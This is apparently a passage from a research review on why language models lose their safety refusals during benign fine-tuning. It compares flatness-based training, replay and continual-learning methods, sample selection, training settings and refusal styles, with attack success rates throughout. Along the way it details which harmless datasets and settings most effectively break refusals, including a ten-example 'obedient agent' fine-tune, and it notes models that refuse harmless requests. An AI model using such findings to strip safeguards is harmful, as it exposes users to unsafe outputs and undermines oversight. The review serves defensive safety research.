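Neither column resembles the conditions under which Qi and colleagues or Guo and colleagues saw refusals collapse. The new task asked for sentiment labels rather than helpful answers, and the learning rate was a twentieth of the one Guo and colleagues used for LoRA. Huang and colleagues remark that harmless data alone didn't effectively break the safety training on any of the three datasets they simulated. They also fine-tuned on general instructions, which might be expected to do more damage, but only with harmful examples mixed in. Wang, Huang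 and colleagues (2025) found in *Panacea* that defences of this kind fail within a few steps of fine-tuning on harmful data.

In a side result, Liu and colleagues found that when a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, perturbing roughly the first 20 of Llama-2's 32 layers led to 14.6% unsafe answers, while perturbing all 32 led to 23.8%. Also hardening the last layers made the result worse, which is some evidence against the view that they are the weak point, at least when the data are harmful.

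### Flattening the safety loss itself

The closest anyone has come to making the flat aligned checkpoint that the argument calls for is a method called ShaPO, from February 2026. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, apply SAM to the safety-training loss, but perturb only the weights that seem most relevant to safety:

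1. Train a linear classifier to tell safe answers from unsafe ones using the model's final-layer activations.
2. Find the 1% of MLP neurons whose output vectors align best with the direction the classifier has learned.
3. Take SAM's uphill step on the safety loss, but move only those neurons' weights.
4. Update the whole model with the gradient from that worse point.
5. Do this on every fifth training step and train normally on the rest.

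They restrict the perturbation because safety seems to depend heavily on a few neurons. In their measurements, perturbing fewer than 0.5% of the neurons accounted for more than 80% of the worst-case rise in the safety loss.

ShaPO produced a flatter model. The table gives the largest Hessian eigenvalue for Llama-3-8B and its safety win rate, which is how often another model preferred its answers to a reference.

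| Training | Largest eigenvalue | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 42.8% |
| DPO | 15.0 | 69.2% |
| Dr.DPO | 9.5 | 82.5% |
| ShaPO | 6.2 | 85.5% |

Dr.DPO is a version of DPO that tolerates errors in the preference data. Ordinary safety training with DPO lowered the largest eigenvalue by about 40%, which is consistent with Guo and colleagues' claim that safety training flattens the safety loss. But the empirical Fisher that Guo and colleagues measured fell by about 99%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the models, training and sets of weights differ, but the gap is what one would expect if much of the fall in the Fisher came from the model's growing confidence.

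The extra flatness seems to improve safety only a little before any fine-tuning. Averaged over four safety benchmarks and two judges, ShaPO had an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.4%, against 22.9% for DPO. ShaPO's low rate seems to depend on combining its perturbation with Dr.DPO, which reached 2.1% without any sharpness control. When Yang and colleagues added the same selective perturbation to plain DPO, the average ASR according to one judge fell only from 28.8% to 26.3%. Perturbing every weight, as SAM usually does, gave 26.8%, so restricting the perturbation to selected neurons made little difference in that test.

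They also derive a safe radius, the distance the selected weights can move before the safety loss passes a threshold τ:

δ ≈ √(2(τ − L)/λmax)

Here L is the safety loss at the checkpoint and λmax is the largest eigenvalue for those weights. If L stays the same, lowering the eigenvalue from 9.5 to 6.2 makes the radius about 23% larger. A slightly higher learning rate during fine-tuning could cancel that increase. The formula also covers only the selected neurons, and full fine-tuning changes all the others too.

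Yang and colleagues tested ShaPO on unfamiliar harmful requests and with deliberately mislabelled training data. They did not fine-tune any of the finished models on a new task, harmless or otherwise, so their results can't show whether the flatter checkpoint keeps more of its refusals. Testing this wouldn't take much compute. Safety training for Llama-3-8B took 46 minutes with DPO and 89 minutes with ShaPO on two H100 GPUs, and the code is public. Researchers could then fine-tune both models on a dataset such as Alpaca at several learning rates, and compare their refusals where they have learned the new data equally well.

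## Continual-learning methods applied to safety behaviour

The argument from flatness relies on the assumption that a model which stops refusing has forgotten its safety training much as a classifier forgets an old task. If so, methods that reduce ordinary forgetting should also preserve refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six continual-learning methods.

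They gave the base version of Llama-2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that only look harmful. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on school maths (GSM8K), the sentiment of film reviews or Python code. These are the methods they compared with plain fine-tuning:

- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights with large Fisher values.
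- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the model's last hidden state on the new examples, so it needs no safety data.
- A-GEM computes the gradient on stored safety examples at each step. If the new task's update would raise the loss on them, it removes the conflicting part.
- Refresh trains on stored safety examples alongside the new ones, and takes a small, noisy step uphill before each update.
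- Dark experience replay (DER) penalises changes in the model's outputs on stored safety examples.
- MagMax merges models after training. For each weight, it keeps whichever change from the base model is larger, the one after safety training or the one after the new task.

The table shows the results with entirely harmless data. The attack success rate (ASR) is an average over three sets of harmful requests, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

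| Method | Maths: ASR | Maths: accuracy | Sentiment: ASR | Sentiment: accuracy | Code: ASR | Code: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Refresh | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
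| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

All three methods that use stored safety examples kept the attack success rate below 2%, and needed only 250 examples for maths and sentiment and 500 for code. Qi and colleagues had much less success mixing safety examples into Alpaca, but they couldn't use OpenAI's original safety data. Alssum and colleagues stored examples from the model's own safety training, so their experiment is a better test of replay.

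### How DER works

Before fine-tuning, DER runs the aligned model on each stored harmful request x and saves z, the scores the model gives to every possible next token. It then minimises

new-task loss + λ · average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

where f(x) is the current model's scores and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the aligned model gave a refusal token a score of 5 and "Sure" a score of 2. If fine-tuning changes these to 4 and 3.5, the model still prefers to refuse, but the penalty is already 1² + 1.5² = 3.25. DER therefore resists drift before any answer changes. Ordinary replay, which only rewards the correct answer, would add much less to the loss at this point, about 0.43.

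Alssum and colleagues call DER the best method overall, but A-GEM did about as well when the fine-tuning data was harmless. Its ASR was within a point of DER's on every task, and its accuracy was slightly higher. DER's advantage comes mainly from runs in which a tenth of the data was harmful. In those runs, the DER model trained on maths refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 1.3% for the plain model. Some of DER's safety may therefore come from refusing more requests in general.

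The LwF result is the most surprising, because the method preserved most refusals without using any harmful requests during fine-tuning. Keeping the model's internal state on maths problems close to its old state was apparently enough. LwF also had the lowest maths accuracy, so part of the benefit may come from learning less. The paper reports the same three ASRs for LwF on harmless data and on data that was one-tenth harmful, which may be a copying error. A separate table gives an ASR of 2.8% for LwF on harmless maths data, so the figures for harmless data are probably right.

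### What the comparison leaves out about flatness

None of the six methods was chosen to find flat solutions, and the comparison didn't include SAM, although SAM had reduced forgetting in image classifiers. Refresh is the closest of the six to SAM because its uphill step resembles SAM's. But Refresh also replays refusals, and A-GEM and DER got similar results without an uphill step.

EWC uses curvature more directly than the other methods, but it protected refusals least in the maths runs. This is only weak evidence against curvature as the cause, because EWC uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix and so treats each weight separately. If a sensitive direction is spread evenly over 1,000 weights, the diagonal understates the curvature along it by a factor of 1,000. EWC could therefore allow the movement that weakens refusals.

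### Leaving out harmless examples with large gradients

Instead of adding safety data, a trainer could drop the harmless examples that do the most damage. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, look for them using the gradient norm, which is the length of the gradient that one example produces on its own. For each batch, their method does the following:

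1. Discard examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the batch's average.
2. Compute the gradient norm of each remaining example.
3. Train on a fifth of the batch, choosing the examples with norms closest to the median.

The examples with the largest gradients mostly have short answers. In an audit of 10,000 Dolly examples, answers in the high-gradient group averaged about 12 tokens, compared with 55 in the moderate group and 202 in the low group. Bach and colleagues explain that chat models tend to give long answers, so a one-word target produces a large loss. Short answers also concentrate training on the first few tokens, which largely determine whether a model refuses.

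They first fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 Dolly examples from different parts of this range. VISAGE is Peng and colleagues' score for how safe a model stays when its weights move in random directions.

| Dolly examples | Qwen2.5-7B: VISAGE | Qwen2.5-7B: ASR | Llama-3.1-8B: VISAGE | Llama-3.1-8B: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| High gradient | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |
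| Random | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Moderate gradient | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |

The choice of examples clearly mattered. The table also allows a small test, which the paper doesn't discuss, of whether VISAGE predicts durability under benign fine-tuning. Qwen started with the higher VISAGE score but ended with the higher ASR in all three comparisons. This is evidence against VISAGE as a predictor, though it comes from only two models and the range of perturbations was set separately for each.

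### Refusals over four successive tasks

Bach and colleagues then fine-tuned three chat models on Dolly, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The ASR in the table is the average over the four stages and three random seeds. Forgetting is measured in points of accuracy, as in the classifier experiments, and a negative number means accuracy improved. O-LoRA learns each task in directions perpendicular to those of earlier tasks.

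| Model | Training | ASR | Forgetting | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain | 36.7% | 1.7 | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random examples | 31.1% | −0.4 | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | O-LoRA | 16.5% | 11.4 | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Moderate gradient | 10.2% | 1.8 | 60.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain | 44.2% | −0.2 | 46.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random examples | 31.9% | −0.8 | 46.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | O-LoRA | 23.3% | −4.5 | 47.9% |
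| Llama-3.1-8B | Moderate gradient | 18.3% | 1.7 | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Plain | 16.6% | 18.5 | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Random examples | 11.8% | 19.8 | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | O-LoRA | 6.8% | 12.4 | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Moderate gradient | 6.0% | 4.3 | 58.1% |

Training on moderate-gradient examples cut the attack success rate by more than half in every model, and average task accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Training on fewer examples explains only part of the improvement, because selecting examples at random helped much less. The method also limited learning in Qwen3, where maths accuracy straight after the maths stage was 69.9%, compared with 76.6% with plain fine-tuning.

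The averages don't show whether refusals eroded gradually or collapsed after one task. The attack success rate (ASR) seems to have varied widely between stages, with a standard deviation of 22.5 points for plain fine-tuning of Llama. Task order also mattered. With moderate-gradient examples, Llama's ASR was 18.3% in the original order but about 1% in two other orders.

These results fit poorly with the idea that losing refusals is just another case of forgetting. With plain fine-tuning, Qwen3 forgot the most about earlier tasks but had the lowest ASR, while Llama forgot nothing on average and had the highest. On Qwen2.5, O-LoRA more than halved the ASR, but the model forgot far more of its earlier tasks. Refusal loss and task forgetting can move in opposite directions, even within one model, so measuring how well a model retains ordinary skills may not help much in predicting whether it will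 still refuse harmful requests.

Bach and colleagues conclude that the content of the examples matters more than the size of their gradients, because clipping large gradients lowered Qwen2.5's ASR only to 31.2%. But they trained with AdamW, which already rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so clipping may hardly have changed how far the weights moved. The models' outputs support the conclusion better. After training on high-gradient examples, both models' predictions were closer to those of the pretrained model and further from those of the aligned one. This suggests that the examples push the model in different directions, a difference that a measure of average flatness would miss.

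### Spurious forgetting

A model can fail at an old task because it has lost the knowledge or because it no longer uses knowledge it still has. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) calls the second case spurious forgetting and introduces an experiment to detect it.

Researchers pretrained a small language model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. To see whether the facts were gone, they retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, or to 96% if they finished training on the new people first. The retraining data contained no facts about the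 people in the test, so the model must have kept those facts.

The remedies ranked in a similar order here to their order for refusals. Final accuracy on the original people was 11% with plain training, 13% with the better of two EWC settings, and 77% with replay of a fifth of the old data. This supports treating lost refusals as a form of forgetting, although most of the forgetting in this experiment was not erasure.

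Zheng and colleagues also tested a safety-trained model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. Fine-tuning it on ten examples that taught it to be an "absolutely obedient agent" raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0% to 99.8%. Fine-tuning it on ten refusals then lowered that share to 0.77%. This isn't benign fine-tuning, because Qi and colleagues had designed the obedience examples to break refusals, even though the examples contained nothing explicitly harmful.

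The recovery is also weaker evidence of retained knowledge than the one in the biography experiment, because a model can learn a general habit of refusing from ten examples but can't work out one invented person's birthday from another's. One of the ten examples was a refusal to answer a harmless question, "How can I legally evict a tenant?" Zheng and colleagues don't report whether the repaired model also refused harmless requests.

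The same problem affects the experiments on harmless data in *Safety at One Shot*. A single refusal example repaired models fine-tuned on database queries, school maths or dialogue summaries, with almost no loss of accuracy on those tasks. The attack success rate (ASR) of a Llama 3 model rose from 1.5% to 30.9% after training on summaries and fell to 0% after the repair. But in all nine combinations of model and dataset, the repaired model had a lower ASR than the original model had before fine-tuning. For Mistral-7B, the ASR was 23.6% before fine-tuning and between 16.4% and 18.5% after the repair. The example must therefore have taught these models to refuse more than they originally did, in addition to any refusal behaviour it restored.

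### From remedies to causes

Replay's success shows that a model can learn the new task while keeping the old behaviour, but it doesn't show that curvature caused the forgetting. After a short displacement Δ from the aligned checkpoint, the gradient of the refusal loss is approximately g + HΔ, where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of that loss at the checkpoint. Replay adds this whole gradient to the training signal, so it counteracts damage whether it comes from the slope g or the curvature H.

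In a toy example, a single weight w starts at zero. The new task's loss falls by 1 for every unit that w rises, and replay adds the refusal loss multiplied by 0.2.

- If the refusal loss is 10w, it has a slope but no curvature. The combined gradient is −1 + 2 = 1, so training no longer raises w at all.
- If the refusal loss is 50w², it has curvature but no slope at the start. The combined gradient is −1 + 20w, so w stops at 0.05, where the refusal loss is only 0.125.

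Without replay, the refusal loss would keep rising in both cases. Using A-GEM or DER wouldn't help identify the cause either, because A-GEM responds to the refusals' current gradient and DER to their current outputs. Zheng and colleagues found that the loss surfaces of both the old and new tasks looked flatter when they replayed more old data. But they plotted the surfaces after training, so the flatness may be a result of replay and not the reason it worked.

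Quick recovery of refusals is also ambiguous. The cause may be lost access, where the model still recognises harmful requests but a general push towards compliance overrides this recognition. Alternatively, the weights may have moved only a short distance out of the safety basin, so a few training steps bring them back. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with 10 safety examples after a short fine-tuning run and 50 after a long one, which fits either explanation.

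In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that training on new facts can shift a model's internal representations of all its old facts in a common direction. This hides the old facts but leaves the differences between their representations mostly intact. In OLMo-2-1B, recall of old facts collapsed, then partly returned as training continued on new facts alone. If refusals lost during benign fine-tuning returned in the same way while the weights moved still further from the aligned checkpoint, the weights' closeness to that checkpoint could not explain the recovery.

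However, refusals might not return even if the model had only lost access to them. When the new facts shared a feature that helped predict their answers, the shared shift kept helping the model, and the old facts stayed inaccessible. Complying helps on nearly every example in an instruction dataset, so training may never undo a shift towards complying. Guo and colleagues' models still answered most harmful requests after fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, though usually somewhat fewer than after 100.

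A more decisive test is to edit the weights without showing the model any refusals. Palit and colleagues removed the single strongest direction from each matrix's weight change, which restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Researchers could apply the same edit to a chat model after benign fine-tuning. Because removing the strongest direction also makes the weight change smaller, they should compare the result with a model whose whole weight change has been shrunk to the same size. If only removing the strongest direction restores refusals, and both models perform equally well on the new task, then the fine-tuned model had lost access to its refusal behaviour. If shrinking works just as well, the smaller weight change is enough to explain the recovery.

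The edited model should also refuse the same requests as the original and still answer harmless ones. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports a check of this kind, in which a Qwen model's losses on individual harmful examples correlated at 0.996 with the original model's after three steps of the repair method. By contrast, *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights. This repair could be useful, but its success wouldn't show that the fine-tuned model had retained anything, because the missing direction comes from the original model.

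## Other causes of safety loss: training settings, data and the form of refusals

According to the forgetting formula, the damage to refusals depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights, in which direction, and how steeply the refusal loss rises in that direction. Flattening a checkpoint changes only the steepness. Several researchers explain safety loss with little reference to curvature. Some blame training settings, which mainly affect distance, or the fine-tuning data, which mainly affect direction. Others think the way models learn to refuse makes refusals fragile from the start.

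### Training settings and distance

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings caused much of the safety loss in earlier studies. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with the default settings from Qi and colleagues' work, then searched for a better learning rate, batch size and number of batches combined in each update. They also tried averaging the weights during training. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench, where any answer without a refusal phrase counts as unsafe. MT-Bench tests how well a model follows instructions, and a language model scores the answers out of 10.

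| Training | Dolly: ASR | Dolly: MT-Bench | Alpaca: ASR | Alpaca: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 16.0% | 4.46 | 18.5% | 4.98 |
| Tuned settings | 4.6% | 4.89 | 8.1% | 4.67 |
| Weight averaging | 2.7% | 4.33 | 3.1% | 5.38 |
| Replay of safety examples | 4.8% | 4.30 | 9.8% | 4.97 |
| Penalty on distance | 14.4% | 3.81 | 18.5% | 4.13 |

Tuning the settings more than halved the ASR without any safety data. On Dolly, it also cut the ASR from 63.5% to 13.3% in a Qwen model with 3 billion weights and from 49.0% to 18.3% in Microsoft's Phi-3. Some damage remained, since Peng and colleagues measured an ASR of only 0.2% for Llama-2 on the same requests before fine-tuning.

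Qi and colleagues had already seen the importance of the learning rate in 2023. These are Llama-2's harmfulness rates after one pass through Alpaca:

| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 0.00005 | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

Raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 roughly doubled the harmfulness rate at every batch size. Batch size mattered less, since reducing it from 128 to 16 raised the harmfulness rate by less than half, despite eight times as many updates.

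All these runs started from the same checkpoint, where the refusal loss had the same curvature, so flatness alone would have predicted equal damage. The distance the weights moved therefore complements flatness as an explanation. The clearest evidence that distance matters comes from an experiment in which Kim and colleagues took a weighted average of the original and fine-tuned models, which shortens the displacement without changing its direction. When the two models counted equally, the ASR apparently fell below 3% (the paper's wording is ambiguous), while the MT-Bench score stayed fairly steady.

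Other results fit less well. Kim and colleagues found that fine-tuned models further from the original tended to have a higher ASR, but penalizing large weight changes barely reduced it. The penalty lowered the MT-Bench score, so it did affect training, but they don't report how much closer it kept the models to the original.

Longer training can also reduce the loss of safety, which is puzzling because it usually moves the weights further. When Qi and colleagues trained on Alpaca for five passes instead of one, the harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 23.0% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 16.1% to 13.0% in Llama-2. Kim and colleagues also saw the ASR fall during longer training at a low learning rate. Fraser and colleagues cite another study that found the opposite, and note that researchers usually run such experiments only once, with one combination of settings.

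It's also unclear how much the safer models learned. Kim and colleagues use MT-Bench scores as evidence that tuning the settings didn't sacrifice learning. But *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 5.40 for Llama-2-7B-Chat before any fine-tuning, higher than every score in the first table. The two teams' scores may not be exactly comparable, but a model that had learned nothing from Dolly would probably do well on this test. The loss on unseen Dolly examples would be a better measure of learning. The tuned Llama-2 model also scored lower than the default one on complex harmless prompts (74.8 against 80.5), so it may be safer partly because it helps less.

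### Why weight averaging worked is unclear

Kim and colleagues say that weight averaging works by retaining the original model's safety. Their formula is

new average = η × old average + (1 − η) × current weights

and their best result on Dolly used η = 0.25, according to one of their tables. With this formula, the original weights' share of the average shrinks to a quarter of its previous size at every update. After ten updates, it is about one part in a million. The final average would be almost identical to the latest weights, which can't explain a fall in the ASR from 16.0% to 2.7%.

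The experiments may have used a different procedure from the printed formula, such as pulling the weights back towards the original model after each update. Weight averaging would then be another way of limiting how far fine-tuning moves the weights. The paper also gives η as 0.1 in its setup, so the method needs a clearer description before anyone can draw conclusions about why it works.

### Conflicting results on ordinary Alpaca data

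Training settings also help explain a conflict between two recent studies. Guo and colleagues found that refusals collapsed in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. Wang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 100 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, as a control for another experiment, and found no damage. The table uses the LoRA settings their paper gives for similar runs on 100 examples.

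| | Guo and colleagues | Wang, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Full | LoRA, rank 8, on two kinds of attention matrix |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| Batch size | 20 | 4 |
| Updates | 25 | 250 |
| Harmful requests | 330 from HEx-PHI | 520 from AdvBench |
| Judge | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Measure | Share of unsafe answers | Average score from 1 to 5 |
| Before fine-tuning | 6.2% | 1.01 |
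| After fine-tuning | 75.4% | 1.00 |

The different measures can't explain the conflict. If the average score of 520 answers rounds to 1.00, at most two of them scored above 1, so Wang, Hu and colleagues' model was still refusing nearly everything on their test.

The most likely explanation is the difference between full training and LoRA. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA on 100 Alpaca examples, their own model's ASR was only 2.4%, with the same requests and judge as in the full run. Kim and colleagues also found much less damage with LoRA, which gave an ASR of 3.7% on AdvBench after training on Dolly. The learning rates in the table are misleading because LoRA's higher rate applies to the small added matrices and not to the original weights. For full training, 0.00005 is the higher of the two rates that Qi and colleagues tested.

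LoRA doesn't explain all the differences in safety loss. Guo and colleagues' LoRA model, trained on 5,000 examples, reached an ASR of 44.8%, while Wang, Hu and colleagues' model, trained on 1,000, averaged only 1.13 on AdvBench. Guo and colleagues trained more aggressively, with about 780 updates instead of 300, twice the learning rate and larger LoRA matrices. Their harmful requests may also have been harder to refuse. Wang, Hu and colleagues' model scored 1.69 on another set of requests, HarmBench. The choice of requests can make a large difference. Kim and colleagues' default Llama-2 model had an ASR of 16.0% on AdvBench but 57.5% on WildJailbreak, which tests whether a model resists attempts to get around its refusals.

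Fraser and colleagues note that judges may also disagree about the same answer. The simplest way to settle this would be to run both training setups on the same 100 examples, score all the answers with the same judge, and measure how far the weights moved.

Whether safety collapses under full training may also depend on the model. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random Alpaca examples and tested it on HEx-PHI, which Guo and colleagues also used. The model's average harmfulness score was 1.18 before fine-tuning and 1.13 after. Llama-2 may have had a flatter refusal loss than Llama-3.1, but neither team compared the two. Flatness alone can't explain the conflicting results for Llama-3.1, because the two teams that reported them started from the same checkpoint.

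### Harmless examples that do the most damage

Guan and colleagues also chose 100 harmless examples that they expected to damage safety, and trained on them. The table gives the average harmfulness of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 chosen examples | 3.47 | 3.71 |

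The chosen examples did about as much damage as openly harmful data, which gave a score of 3.55. They also did far more damage than the full dataset they came from, presumably because the other examples in it dilute or counteract their effect. An ordinary customer is unlikely to pick such a set by accident, but a small specialised dataset could happen to contain a high proportion of damaging examples.

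Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, scored each example in a dataset by the direction in which it pushed the weights. They then fine-tuned models with LoRA on groups of 1,000 examples, from the highest predicted risk to the lowest. These are the ASRs for the two extreme groups:

| Model | Dataset | Highest-risk group | Lowest-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
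| Qwen3-8B | Dolly | 71.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Alpaca | 50.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Dolly | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Alpaca | 65.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 45.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 30.0% | 0.2% |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues used the same number of examples and the same training settings for each group, so the damage depended heavily on the content of the examples. The score also left out the size of each example's push on the model. When they included it for Qwen3 on Dolly, the score no longer ranked the groups correctly, and the middle group did the most damage. This suggests that direction mattered more than size, though they don't report how far each group moved the weights.

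Kim and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-2 on Orca did almost no harm to its safety. Its ASR was 0.0% after training on 15,000 examples and 0.2% after 50,000. Both models had higher MT-Bench scores than the one trained on Dolly with default settings. To explain the low ASRs, they measured how closely each dataset resembled a set of safety examples. Orca was the most similar, but they concede that its similarity score of 0.013 is too low to explain much.

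### Drift towards harmful behaviour

To see how the damage builds up, Wang, Zhang and colleagues tracked how far benign fine-tuning moved the weights in two directions. They found the harmful direction by training the aligned model on harmful answers, and the safety direction by giving it more safety training. In all three models in the table above, benign fine-tuning steadily moved the weights along the harmful direction and barely moved them along the safety direction.

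This evidence is weaker than it looks because the two directions came from different kinds of training. Harmful and benign fine-tuning both teach a model to reproduce written answers, while the safety direction came from DPO, which compares pairs of answers. Some of the movement along the harmful direction may therefore reflect fine-tuning in general. Comparing it with movement along the direction from a second harmless dataset would help show how much.

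When Qwen3-8B was trained on Dolly, most of its movement along the harmful direction came first, while its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed. When the same model was trained on 3,000 Alpaca examples, it moved about 8 units along a harmful direction and ended with a safety score of 3.8. With 50,000 examples, it moved about 12 units and ended at −0.3. If it started at about 5 in both cases, moving 1.5 times as far lowered the score by more than four times as much, whereas a quadratic loss would predict 2.25 times. The comparison is rough because the safety score comes from a reward model and isn't a loss, but the pattern fits a safety basin with a steep edge, which curvature at the aligned checkpoint would not reveal.

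### Training a model to answer what it used to refuse

Wang, Hu and colleagues propose a more specific reason why some harmless data weaken safety training. Aligned models sometimes refuse harmless requests, for example because they are worded like dangerous ones. Fine-tuning on helpful answers to such requests trains the model to answer where it would have refused, and this change may carry over to harmful requests.

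They tested this with four sets of 100 harmless requests. The answers were the same in every set, but the model's initial tendency to refuse the requests differed.

| Requests refused before fine-tuning | Harmfulness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

The ordinary Alpaca control used the same answers with the original requests and scored 1.00. The result comes from one model and one random seed, but harmfulness rose at every step.

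A high initial refusal rate on the training requests was not enough by itself to cause a large loss of safety. In another experiment, the model initially refused 94% of the requests in one training set and 91% in another, but its ASR after fine-tuning was 5% with the first set and 69% with the second. Only the requests in the first set shared an obvious feature, which let the model learn a narrow exception instead of becoming less inclined to refuse in general.

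Wang, Hu and colleagues tried to confirm their explanation by training models on the same requests paired with refusals. If replacing refusals with answers causes the damage, this training should cause none. Both models refused every harmful request, but in a separate test of 200 ordinary requests, one refused all of them and the other refused 66.5%. The team accepts that this control failed, because a model that refuses almost indiscriminately would pass any safety test.

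They also compared the weight changes, but only in one kind of attention matrix and early in training. The changes from the damaging data had cosine similarities of 0.14 and 0.30 with those from two harmful datasets, compared with 0.11 and 0.29 for ordinary data. If these matrices are representative, only a small fraction of an update may be damaging, and most of the weight change may have little to do with refusal.

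This explanation is compatible with the flatness explanation if fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction where the refusal loss curves steeply. The data would then determine the direction in the forgetting formula, and a flatter checkpoint would help. But if training a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse raises the refusal loss from the first step, the damage comes from the slope of that loss, which a flatter checkpoint may not reduce.

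If damage depended only on average flatness and how far the weights moved, any two harmless datasets that moved them equally far would do similar damage. Nobody has reported both the slope and the curvature of the refusal loss along the weight changes produced by a damaging dataset and an ordinary one. Those measurements would show whether flattening the checkpoint could protect against the most damaging harmless data.

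### Refusals that resemble arbitrary strings

Developers often train models to refuse with stock phrases. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes refusals easy to learn but also to lose. When they gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful requests, about half its answers began with "I cannot provide information". In answers to harmless requests, the most common five-word opening appeared only about 1% of the time.

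Zhang and colleagues trained models to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or an unrelated fixed sentence. The models learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps and also produced them for new harmful requests. They then measured the gradient that different answers to the same four harmful requests would produce in the output layer of Llama-3-8B.

| Answer | Loss | Gradient norm |
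|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 |
| Arbitrary fixed string | 7.09 | 54.4 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 |
| Natural response to the particular request | 1.23 | 7.3 |

In this study, a natural response explains what is wrong with the request and redirects the user. Its gradient was about an eighth as large as that of a fixed refusal, mostly because the model already assigned natural responses a much higher probability, which made their loss lower. Dividing each gradient by its loss gives 8.7 for the fixed refusal and 6.0 for the natural response. The measurement doesn't show how easily later training would undo either kind of refusal.

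In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained three base models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers, then fine-tuned them on 10,000 Alpaca examples. They then measured the harmful rate, which is the share of answers to AdvBench prompts that a judge scored 3 or higher out of 5.

| Model | Fixed, after safety training | Fixed, after Alpaca | Natural, after safety training | Natural, after Alpaca |
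|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

Models trained on natural responses ended up safer in every case, partly because they started safer, but both kinds of refusal eroded badly. In Qwen, the harmful rate rose by 29.9 points with natural responses and only 25.6 with fixed ones. With natural responses, all three models still kept a larger share of the answers that had been safe before fine-tuning on Alpaca. Qwen kept 58%, compared with 50% for fixed responses, and Llama kept 61%, compared with 35%.

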